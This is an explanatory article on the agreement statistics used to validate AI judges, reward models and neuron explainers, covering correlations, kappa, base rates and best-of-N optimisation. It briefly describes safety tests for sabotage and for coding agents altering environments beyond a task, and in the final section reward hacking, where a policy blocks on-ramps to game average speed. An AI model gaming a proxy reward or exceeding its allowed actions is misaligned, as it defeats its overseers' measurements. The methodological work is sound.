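# What scale-invariant agreement metrics hide when validating AI judges and explainers

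## How AI judges, reward models and explainers are checked against a reference

Developers of large AI systems now use other AI systems to do much of the evaluation. An AI judge is a language model or classifier that scores or labels an AI system's outputs in place of a person. A reward model gives each response a numerical score, which developers use to train another model or to choose among several responses. An explainer is a model that writes a short description of what a neuron or feature inside a network responds to. A feature is a direction or learned component in the network's activations. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into many parts, few of them active at once. People could do each of these jobs, but it would be impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons or for every response in a training run.

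The makers of an AI judge, reward model or explainer usually compare it with a reference (human labels or known facts) before relying on it. They summarize the comparison in one agreement statistic, which always discards some information. Scale-invariant statistics stay the same when all the scores shift or stretch together, so a judge can score everything two points too high and still show perfect agreement. Whether this matters depends on how people use the scores.

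### One case of each

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that tests a model for one chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or encouraging a user's delusions. An AI agent invents scenarios and plays them out with the model under test, and a judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. To check the judge, the team hand-labelled 40 transcripts from across the score range and computed the Spearman correlation between their scores and those of several candidate judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.86, and the team used it as the judge in the 16-model comparison they released with the tool.

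Safety assessments can depend on scores like these. Anthropic has used Petri, a related tool with its own judge model, in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models will sabotage AI research.

For reward models the usual check is a benchmark of preferred and dispreferred answers. The models learn from pairs of responses in which a person or an automatic check has marked one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the rewards r(A) and r(B) translate into a probability that A is the better response:

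P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the difference between the two rewards affects this probability, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The original RewardBench benchmark counts how often a model gives the chosen response the higher reward. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one correct response against three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Developers use such scores to help choose a reward model for training. Researchers still compare new reward models on them, as in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), although *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench was a useful proxy but did not always predict the quality of the trained model.

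Checking explainers against a reference goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token (a word or word fragment) of a text. The explanation's score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations. Just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring 0.8 or more, which OpenAI took to mean that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour.

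The check fits the purpose that *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives for most such explanations, which is to approximate the function from input to activation in human-readable form. Some papers still use Pearson correlation for this check, for instance *Explanations that Transfer* (2026). Researchers use explanation scores to compare sparse autoencoders and to pick out individual features. Steering a model through its features, tracing its circuits and inspecting it by hand often depend on which features are picked, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) points out. OpenAI's long-term aim was to detect safety problems before and after deployment.

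### Statistics for scores and rankings

Let xᵢ be the reference score for case i and yᵢ the AI's score, with x̄ and ȳ their averages over n cases. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Pearson's r measures how closely the cases lie to a straight line, from −1 (a falling line) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a rising line). The formula subtracts each set of scores' average and divides by its spread, so r doesn't depend on either. Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that multiplying every predicted activation by a positive number and adding a constant leaves r unchanged, while a nonlinear change that preserves the order generally changes it. OpenAI's procedure included a calibration step that fitted the predictions to the real activations with a straight line. This step had no effect on the score whenever the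 fitted slope was positive.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Without ties it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of case i. A value of 1 means that the judge and the reference put all cases in the same order, whatever numbers they used to do it.

Kendall's τ works on pairs of cases. Let C be the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, and M = n(n − 1)/2 the number of all pairs. The common version, which corrects for ties, is

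τ_b = (C − D) / √[(M − Tₓ)(M − Tᵧ)]

where Tₓ and Tᵧ count the pairs tied on each rater's scores. Kendall's τ is the easiest of the three correlations to put into words: with no ties, 0.6 means that the two raters agree on the order of 80% of pairs.

Pairwise accuracy, the reward-model statistic, is close kin to it:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs with r(chosen) > r(rejected)) / (all pairs tested)

If a benchmark tested every possible pair and there were no ties, τ would equal twice this accuracy, minus one. Real benchmarks compare only responses to the same prompt, so accuracy is also unaffected by score shifts that differ between prompts. For example, if a reward model scored every answer to one question five points higher and every answer to another five points lower, its accuracy would stay the same.

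### Statistics for yes-or-no labels

Many decisions need a label, so the score has to be converted into one using a cutoff. In *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbots for behaviours linked to users' delusions, a judge gives a score from 0 to 10, and a separate cutoff for each behaviour turns it into yes or no. Earlier work had chosen the cutoffs to maximise precision. The labels matched human ones 77.9% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.566.

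A two-by-two table is enough to define these terms. The counts below come from a worked example in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), recast here as 100 transcripts.

| | Judge flags the transcript | Judge does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour present** | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| **Behaviour absent** | 20 false positives (FP) | 30 true negatives (TN) |

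- Sensitivity, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of real cases that the judge catches: 40 of 50, or 0.80.
- Specificity, TN / (TN + FP), is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone: 30 of 50, or 0.60.
- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flags that are right: 40 of 60, or 0.67.
- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases in which the behaviour is present: 50 of 100, or 0.50.

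Accuracy is the share of labels that match, here 0.70. Cohen's kappa starts from accuracy and subtracts the agreement that two raters with these label frequencies would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = ππ̂ + (1 − π)(1 − π̂)

Here pₒ is the accuracy, π the base rate and π̂ the share of cases that the judge flags. Chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.50 in the example, so kappa is 0.40, which means the judge gets 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With more than two categories, pₑ is the product of the two raters' frequencies for each category, summed over all categories.

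If the two error counts are swapped, so that the judge misses 20 real cases and raises 10 false alarms, accuracy is still 0.70 and kappa is still 0.40, but sensitivity drops to 0.67 and precision rises to 0.80. A team screening for dangerous behaviour would care a great deal which of the two judges it had, but it couldn't distinguish them by accuracy or kappa. It couldn't use correlations either, since Rao and Callison-Burch show that on yes-or-no labels Pearson, Spearman and Kendall's τ_b all equal the phi coefficient, which is also unchanged by the swap.

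### What each statistic ignores

In the table below, "same" means the statistic does not change. The first three changes apply only to the AI's scores; the reference and any cutoff stay fixed. The base-rate column shows the effect of changing the share of positive cases while sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. For the three correlations, the last two columns refer to yes-or-no labels.

| Statistic | Shift | Stretch | Any order-preserving change | Change of base rate | Swap of false positives and false negatives |
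|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | same | same | can change | can change | same |
| Spearman | same | same | same | can change | same |
| Kendall's τ_b | same | same | same | can change | same |
| Pairwise accuracy | same | same | same | same | does not apply |
| Accuracy | can change | can change | can change | can change | same |
| Cohen's kappa | can change | can change | can change | can change | same |
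| Sensitivity, specificity | can change | can change | can change | same | can change |
| Precision | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change |

Kappa is often mentioned alongside the correlations, but it is not strictly scale-invariant. If the cutoff is 7 and every score rises by one point, all the 6s become flags, which will usually change kappa. Kappa also carries a mild penalty for flagging too much or too little. Rao and Callison-Burch prove that kappa equals phi exactly when the judge and the reference have the same share of positives, and is otherwise closer to zero. In the example, kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408.

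Kappa's weakness is that it depends on label frequencies as well as the judge's accuracy. The same judge, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, has a kappa of 0.80 when half the cases are positive and about 0.14 when 1% are.

### Three blind spots, one of them from scale invariance

Scale invariance explains why a metric misses errors in level and spread, but not everything else an agreement number fails to show. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative scenario in which a judge scores answers 0.3 points lower than humans do, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, also distinguishes correlation, which shows whether the judge keeps the experts' order, from agreement, which shows whether it assigns the same labels, and recommends interpreting the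 two separately.

A shift in a judge's scores cancels out in a comparison of two models only if it is the same for both. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge gave outputs from GPT models an average of 3.85 where human raters gave 3.52, and outputs from Claude models 3.56 where humans gave 3.40. The GPT models therefore led by 0.29 points in the judge's scores and by 0.12 in the human scores. The Spearman correlations reported for the same validation sample, which average 0.30, do not show the size or direction of that difference.

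Invariance is sometimes desirable. An explanation's predicted activations have no natural unit, so it makes little sense to penalize an explanation for its choice of unit. In best-of-N sampling, a model drafts N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the reward model here as a reranker, so only the order of the rewards matters. In training, the size of the reward differences also shapes what the model learns. Malik and colleagues account for this in one part of their benchmark, using questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. They check whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the best- and worst-scored right ones. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, would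 not affect that comparison, but a nonlinear rescaling could.

A separate problem is that a summary over all cases gives little weight to the tail, the small share of cases with the most extreme scores. Suppose a judge ranks 10,000 transcripts perfectly except that it reverses the order of the top 100. Spearman's ρ is then 0.999998 and Kendall's τ is 0.9998, yet anyone who picks the top-scoring transcript gets the one that belongs in 100th place. Average squared error, which is not scale-invariant, can hide the same fault if the top scores are close together. Pearson's correlation may hide or reveal it, since a few very large values may dominate the result. Gupta and colleagues say they care more about the extremes than the whole distribution because they apply a cutoff. So they also sorted scores into low, medium and high bands, and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently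 in the low and high bands. This check suits their purpose better than the 0.86, though dividing 40 transcripts among three bands leaves few in each.

The base-rate blind spot comes from the choice of validation cases. Precision shows the dependence most plainly:

precision = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

As the base rate π falls, false alarms from the harmless majority come to outnumber the true flags, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A validation set with many positive cases does not show this unless someone recalculates the share of flags that are correct, using the base rate expected in use. Pairwise benchmarks fix the mix of good and bad responses by design, because every pair includes a good one.

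Graded scores have a similar problem because correlations tend to rise when the sample covers a wider range. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a check on 300 responses that the researchers selected to widen the range of judge scores. They warn that this selection raises the agreement figures, which hold only for that subset. The 40 Bloom transcripts also came from across the score range, so the correlation of 0.86 may not hold for a run where nearly every transcript scores 1 or 2.

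## What the formulas leave out about level, spread and base rate

An AI judge's scores can differ from human scores in three ways. Their average can be too high or too low, their spread can be too wide or too narrow, and they can fail to rise and fall with the human scores. The average squared difference between the two sets of scores splits exactly into these parts. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the human and judge scores, sₓ and sᵧ their standard deviations (dividing by n), and r Pearson's correlation. Then

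(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)² = (ȳ − x̄)² + (sᵧ − sₓ)² + 2sₓsᵧ(1 − r)

The last two terms add up to the variance of the differences, sₓ² + sᵧ² − 2r·sₓsᵧ. Pearson's r appears only in the final term. When r is 1, that term is zero, but the other two can still be any size.

### A perfect correlation and no cases flagged

Suppose people score ten transcripts from 1 to 10 for how severe some behaviour is, and the judge's score is always half the human score plus one.

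| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| **Judge** | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| **Difference** | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | −2.5 | −3 | −3.5 | −4 |

The Pearson and Spearman correlations between the judge's scores and the human scores are both 1. The judge's average is 3.75 against a human average of 5.5, a bias of −1.75, and its scores have half the spread of the human scores. The mean squared error is 5.125, of which 3.0625 comes from the difference in level, 2.0625 from the difference in spread and none from scatter. At Bloom's cutoff of 7, people flag four transcripts and the judge flags none, because its highest score is 6.

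The average bias understates the error among the severe cases. The judge scores the four mildest transcripts 0.25 points too low on average, and the four most severe 3.25 points too low. Adding 1.75 to every judge score would remove the average bias, but the judge would still flag only two of the four most severe transcripts.

A high correlation means that recalibrating the judge would work, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so. Because the scores here lie exactly on a line, anyone who knew the line could recover the human scores, or just move the judge's cutoff to 4.5. Another judge with the right average and spread but a correlation of 0.69 would have the same mean squared error, but no shift or stretch of its scores would recover the human ones.

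### Concordance and limits of agreement

Medical statisticians argued about this in the 1980s, when researchers routinely used correlation to decide whether a new instrument could replace an old one. Two remedies from that decade are still standard.

In 1989 Lawrence Lin proposed the concordance correlation coefficient, which falls with all three kinds of error:

ρ_c = 2r·sₓsᵧ / [sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

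The concordance coefficient equals 1 only when every pair of scores matches, and it is never further from zero than Pearson's r. In the example it is 8.25 / 13.375, or about 0.62 (0.63 in software that divides by n − 1). You still can't tell from a single coefficient which kind of error lowered it, or where on the scale the error lies. Concordance is 0.77 for the four mildest transcripts and 0.10 for the four most severe, while r is 1 in both groups.

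Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, expressed agreement in the units of the measurement. They calculated the difference between the two readings for each subject, then the mean d and standard deviation s of those differences. The limits of agreement are d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s, or roughly d ± 2s. If the differences are normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between these limits.

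Bland and Altman's example compared two meters for measuring how fast a person can breathe out, using 17 people. The correlation was 0.94 and the mean difference only −2.1 litres per minute, but the limits of agreement ran from about −80 to +76, too wide for clinical use. In another example, two ways of measuring oxygen saturation differed by 0.42 percentage points on average, a small but real bias, but the limits of −2.0 to 2.8 were narrow enough for doctors to use the new method. The tolerable difference depends on the decision at stake, and Bland and Altman wanted researchers to set it beforehand.

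Bland and Altman also recommended plotting each difference against the average of the two readings. For the judge above, the points would fall on a straight line from +0.5 down to −4. The limits, about −4.7 and +1.2, describe this pattern badly because their calculation assumes the error is random, when it grows with severity. The plot would make this problem obvious. Taking logarithms first can help when differences grow in proportion to the size of the measurement. For more complicated patterns, Bland and Altman rely on the plot.

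Small samples make the limits uncertain. The standard error of each limit is about √(3s²/n), so with 17 people the lower limit could lie anywhere from −114 to −45. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand for Bloom, and with a sample of that size the margin would be about 0.55s on either side of each limit.

The reference itself may also be unreliable. Repeat readings on the same breathing meter could differ by 43 litres per minute for one model and 56 for the other, so even a perfect new meter would have disagreed with the old one. Human graders have the same problem. In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three people marked each of 45 exam answers out of 100 without knowing who or what had written it. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 23.9 points on average. The benchmark's AI judge had a correlation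 of 0.76 with the average human mark, a mean absolute error of 10.8 points and a mean bias of −0.01.

The bias alone would have made the judge look almost perfect, because its high and low errors cancelled out. The error of 10.8 points is more informative, and looks reasonable compared with the spread among the graders. Nagl and colleagues also re-scored the answers with five other judges, which differed in strictness but ranked the 12 AI systems much as the first judge did (Spearman 0.92 to 0.97). The ranking therefore depends little on which judge is used, but the share of answers above the pass mark of 50 depends more on that choice because some judges are stricter than others.

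Altman and Bland look back at the 1986 paper in *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement* and report that it had been cited more than 27,000 times.

### One number under five names

To prove that the correlations all equal phi on yes-or-no labels, Rao and Callison-Burch need only the four counts of the two-by-two table. Code "behaviour present" as 1 and "absent" as 0, and Pearson's formula becomes the phi coefficient:

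φ = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FN)(FP + TN)(TP + FP)(FN + TN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient, common in machine learning, is the same formula under another name.

Spearman's ρ replaces labels with ranks. When the labels are binary, all the 0s share one rank and all the 1s share a higher one, so ranking only shifts and stretches the labels, which doesn't change Pearson's r.

For Kendall's τ_b, a pair of transcripts is in the same order for both raters only if one is a true positive and the other a true negative, so there are TP·TN such pairs. A pair is in opposite orders only if one is a false negative and the other a false positive, which gives FN·FP pairs. There are (TP + FN)(FP + TN) pairs not tied on the reference and (TP + FP)(FN + TN) pairs not tied on the judge's labels. Substituting these counts into Kendall's formula gives phi again.

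A paper that reports all five therefore reports the same statistic five times. The identity holds only when both labels occur in both columns. If a judge never flags anything, the denominator is zero and phi is undefined. The identity also does not extend to scores from 1 to 10, where the correlations can differ.

The same counts show why kappa is never larger in size than phi. Let A = (TP + FN)(FN + TN) and B = (TP + FP)(FP + TN). Then

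κ = 2(TP·TN − FP·FN) / (A + B)

φ = 2(TP·TN − FP·FN) / 2√(AB)

Kappa and phi have the same numerator. Kappa's denominator is at least as large as phi's, because A + B − 2√(AB) equals (√A − √B)², which can't be negative. The denominators are equal only when A = B, which happens when the judge flags as many cases as the reference does. A gap between kappa and phi is therefore a sign that the judge flags too many or too few cases.

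The gap doesn't show whether false positives or false negatives are more common. Swapping their counts swaps A and B, which leaves A + B, AB and the shared numerator unchanged. The F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), is also unchanged by the swap, even though it combines precision and sensitivity.

Panels of judges bring in two more coefficients, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, both of which measure how far the judges agree with one another. For N cases with yes-or-no labels from R judges, Rao and Callison-Burch show that

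α = κ_F + (1 − κ_F) / (NR)

With three judges, 100 cases and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, Krippendorff's alpha is higher by 0.0013. Neither coefficient uses the reference labels, so judges that make the same mistakes can score well on both.

### When the judge declines to answer

Many judges can also answer "cannot assess". Researchers must then decide how to handle those cases before they compute anything, and the choice changes what the statistic measures. Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate this with 100 cases. The human and the judge both answer yes on 30, both answer no on 20 and both abstain on 10. They give opposite answers on 20, ten in each direction. On the remaining 20, one abstains and the other answers yes or no, with five cases for each of the four possible combinations.

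| Treatment of abstentions | Cases counted | Accuracy | Kappa | Judge's share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 70 | 0.714 | 0.416 | 57% |
| Count them as "no" | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 | 45% |
| Keep a third category | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 | 45% |

Leaving abstentions out measures agreement on the cases where both sides were willing to commit. This matches agreement over all cases only if the abstentions are unrelated to how the two would have answered, perhaps after allowing for known features of the case. Judges that abstain on hard cases will look better than they are. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore want the share of cases covered reported next to the result. (Their formula for that share multiplies the two sides' rates of answering, which would give 64% here. It holds only if the two abstain independently. In their table they often abstain on the same cases, and 70% remain.)

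Even when coverage is high, abstentions can inflate measured sensitivity. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a dangerous behaviour and a judge would catch 90 of them. If it abstains on the ten it would have missed, coverage is 99.9% and measured sensitivity rises from 90% to 100%.

Counting abstentions as "no" removes the difference between a transcript that the judge found harmless and one that it could not assess. It also lowers the apparent rate of the behaviour, from 57% to 45% in the table. A third category keeps the difference, but ordinary kappa then counts a disagreement between "yes" and "no" the same as one between "yes" and "cannot assess". A weighted kappa can count them differently, but someone has to choose the weights. The five-way identity also no longer holds with three categories. If an abstention counts as a half, Spearman's and Pearson's correlations can differ.

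### The same judge at two base rates

The table shows results for the earlier judge, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, on two sets of 10,000 transcripts. Half the transcripts in one set contain the behaviour, compared with 1% in the other. The last column adds a judge that never flags anything.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 1%, never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 4,500 | 90 | 0 |
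| False negatives | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| False positives | 500 | 990 | 0 |
| True negatives | 4,500 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.80 | 0.26 | undefined |
| Precision | 90% | 8% | undefined |

Accuracy is the same at both base rates and is highest for the useless judge. Rewriting phi in terms of the base rate π and the share of cases flagged, π̂, shows why it drops although the judge's error rates have not changed:

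φ = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × √[π(1 − π) / π̂(1 − π̂)]

The first factor, Youden's J, is 0.80 in both sets. In the second factor, π falls from 50% to 1%, but π̂ falls only to 10.8% because of false alarms on harmless transcripts. Kappa falls further than phi because the judge now flags almost eleven times as many transcripts as it should.

A developer who reported the judge's flag rate as the rate of bad behaviour would report 10.8% when the true rate was 1%. The flag rate would also understate differences between models, rising only to 11.6% for a model that misbehaves twice as often, in 2% of transcripts. Formulas can correct these rates when both of the judge's error rates are known.

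At a 1% base rate and the same sensitivity, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.1% for half its flags to be correct. A small validation set is not enough to show this, because even with no false alarms, 95% confidence requires about 330 harmless transcripts.

At a low base rate, kappa can also be higher for the more dangerous of two judges, the one that misses more real cases. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, 10 of 100 cases are positive and the judge catches five of them with no false alarms. Its accuracy is 0.95, its phi 0.69 and its kappa 0.64. At the same base rate, the judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 misses only one of the ten positives but scores lower on all three statistics, with an accuracy of 0.90, a phi of 0.62 and a kappa of 0.59.

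Base rates differ a lot between systems under the same test. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) used an AI judge to check whether coding agents had changed their computing environment more than a task required, for example by installing packages. On code-generation tasks, the judge flagged between 0% and 10% of runs, depending on the agent and its underlying model. A kappa measured on one combination of agent and model would not apply to another, even if the judge's error rates did. The lowest flag rates limit how high the judge's false-alarm rate can be. For one agent it flagged 0.17% of runs, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.17% of that agent's harmless runs.

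Pooling several behaviours can also hide poor agreement on a rare one. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a judge applying two criteria, one met in 80% of cases with a kappa of 0.9 and the other in 5% with a kappa of 0.2. The average of the two kappas is 0.55, but they estimate that a single kappa over all the decisions would be near 0.85. If the rare criterion is the dangerous one, the pooled kappa barely reflects agreement on it.

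### The kappa paradox and the replies to it

Thompson and Walter discussed how strongly kappa depends on the base rate, or prevalence, in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988). Two years later, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti gave the problem its usual name, the paradox of high agreement but low kappa. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014), Shankar and Bangdiwala compare two sets of 100 cases, with the raters agreeing on 85 in each. Kappa is 0.70 when the agreed cases divide into 40 yes and 45 no, but 0.32 when they divide into 80 yes and 5 no.

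Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a second paradox, in which kappa can be higher for raters who differ more in how often they say yes. In another pair of examples from Shankar and Bangdiwala, the raters agree on 60% of cases. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says yes to 60% of cases and the other to 70%, and 0.26 when the rates are 60% and 30%. Less agreement is expected by chance when the raters lean in opposite directions, so the same 60% agreement gives a higher kappa. Phi also rises, from 0.13 to 0.31, so the examples are consistent with the inequality between kappa and phi.

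The proposed replies pull in different directions. Cicchetti and Feinstein themselves recommended two figures in place of one:

agreement on yes = 2a / (2a + b + c)

agreement on no = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Here a counts the cases where both raters say yes, d counts those where both say no, and b and c count the two kinds of disagreement. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* also favours this pair as the most informative for doctors. Ted Byrt and colleagues proposed the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which is twice the accuracy minus one. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced AC1, which has the same form as kappa but replaces chance agreement with 2p(1 − p), where p is the average proportion of yes ratings across the two raters.

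The table applies these to three of the examples in Shankar and Bangdiwala.

| Both yes | Disagree | Both no | Accuracy | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Agreement on yes | Agreement on no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 80 | 15 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0 |

In the last row, the raters never agree on a "no". Kappa is slightly negative, which is a reasonable warning, while PABAK and AC1 suggest strong agreement. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer Bangdiwala's own coefficient, B, together with a chart of the counts, but B is also about 0.90 here.

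Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make the general case against replacing kappa with AC1. They point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the chance that two independent raters disagree when both say yes at rate p. When accuracy is fixed and both raters say yes equally often, AC1 rises as one label becomes rarer, although a rare label makes high accuracy easier to reach. Two raters who each say yes to 90% of cases must agree on at least 80% of them. At that minimum, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has a separate use, but reject applying kappa's verbal labels, such as "substantial" agreement, to it. They also think that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems, since any sensible measure must account for prevalence.

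Their objection rules out using AC1 or PABAK alone for rare dangerous behaviour. At the 1% base rate, the judge with 8% precision has a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.89. The judge that never flags anything scores higher on both, with a PABAK of 0.98 and an AC1 of 0.99.

A low kappa can also reflect real disagreement. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratings of two vets who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog should breed. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18. They agreed on only one dog that should not breed and disagreed on seven, so agreement on "no" was just 22%. The uneven split between yes and no also lowered kappa, which rose to 0.77 when the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements divided almost evenly between the two. Kowalska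 and colleagues recommend PABAK and similar figures as aids to reading kappa, not replacements for it.

Researchers who validate AI judges have used most of these remedies. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are skewed by design, and uses raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), a study of search results, uses AC1 as its main measure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and Krippendorff's alpha because nearly every label can be "no" in some safety tests. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses AI judges to confirm successful attacks on a model, calls tests of a weak model an extreme case of the paradox. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) adds that correcting for chance is irrelevant when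 the reference labels are treated as the truth.

Citing the kappa paradox does not show whether the judge is any good. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality rating despite exact agreement on 78.6% of items, and attributes the low kappa to one rating dominating. This explains how the two figures can occur together, but not whether the raters agreed on any of the items that got an unusual rating, which is the question that matters when the unusual rating means danger.

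Cicchetti and Feinstein come closest to an answer with two figures, one for agreement on "yes" and one for agreement on "no". For the judge at the 1% base rate, agreement on "no" is 0.95 and agreement on "yes" is only 0.15. But agreement on "yes" equals the F1 score, so it stays the same if misses and false alarms are swapped. A judge with 990 misses and 10 false alarms would also get 0.15.

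## Mathematical results on optimising a well-correlated score

An agreement statistic averages over a whole validation set, but a system that optimises a score mostly selects outputs with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 responses to a prompt, giving its ten highest scores to the ten worst responses and ranking the other 9,990 perfectly. Spearman's ρ between its scores and true quality is about 0.994, and its pairwise accuracy is 99.8%.

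Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, so it selects one of the ten whenever at least one is drawn. Each draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one of them. The table gives quality as a percentile among the 10,000 responses.

| Draws (N) | Chance of picking one of the ten worst | Average quality of the pick | Average quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
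| 1 | 0.1% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 93.9 | 96.9 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 89.6 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 36.8 | 99.9 |

Quality peaks at 31 draws. Past about 690 draws, best-of-N does worse on average than a single random response. The correlation stays at 0.994 because it is calculated over the 10,000 responses and doesn't depend on N. Training a model on the reward has a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring responses more common.

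### How much a correlation guarantees

People usually pick a flawed reward because it matches what they want across the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this idea. A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions; for a language model, it is the probability of each response. Let R be the true reward and P the proxy that the developer optimises. P is an r-correlated proxy if its Pearson correlation with R is r > 0 over the situations and actions that occur under some base policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for P earns less true reward than the base policy.

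One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. The true aim is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let the highway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward of any new policy π. Write π₀ for the base policy, J(π, R) for the average true reward that π earns, and σ for the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. Then

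[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, P) − J(π₀, P)] / σ_P − √[(1 − r²) · χ²] }

The left side is the gain in true reward, in standard deviations. The first term in the braces is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations. The last term is a penalty that depends on 1 − r², the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not account for, and on the chi-squared divergence, χ², which measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Each pair of situation and action has a ratio of its frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the base policy, and χ² is the average of that ratio under the new policy, minus one.

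The proof starts by standardising both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The combination P − rR then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to the new policy can change the mean of this combination by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

For best-of-N, χ² is (N − 1)² / (2N − 1), which is 7.3 at N = 16 and 499 at N = 1,000. In the opening example, with scores and quality both expressed as percentiles, r is 0.994. The bound then guarantees that the average pick is at or above the 86th percentile for N = 16, but this guaranteed minimum falls to the 29th percentile for N = 1,000. At about N = 500, the bound stops guaranteeing any improvement over a random response. This happens at N = 29 if the correlation is 0.9, and at N = 9 if it is 0.7.

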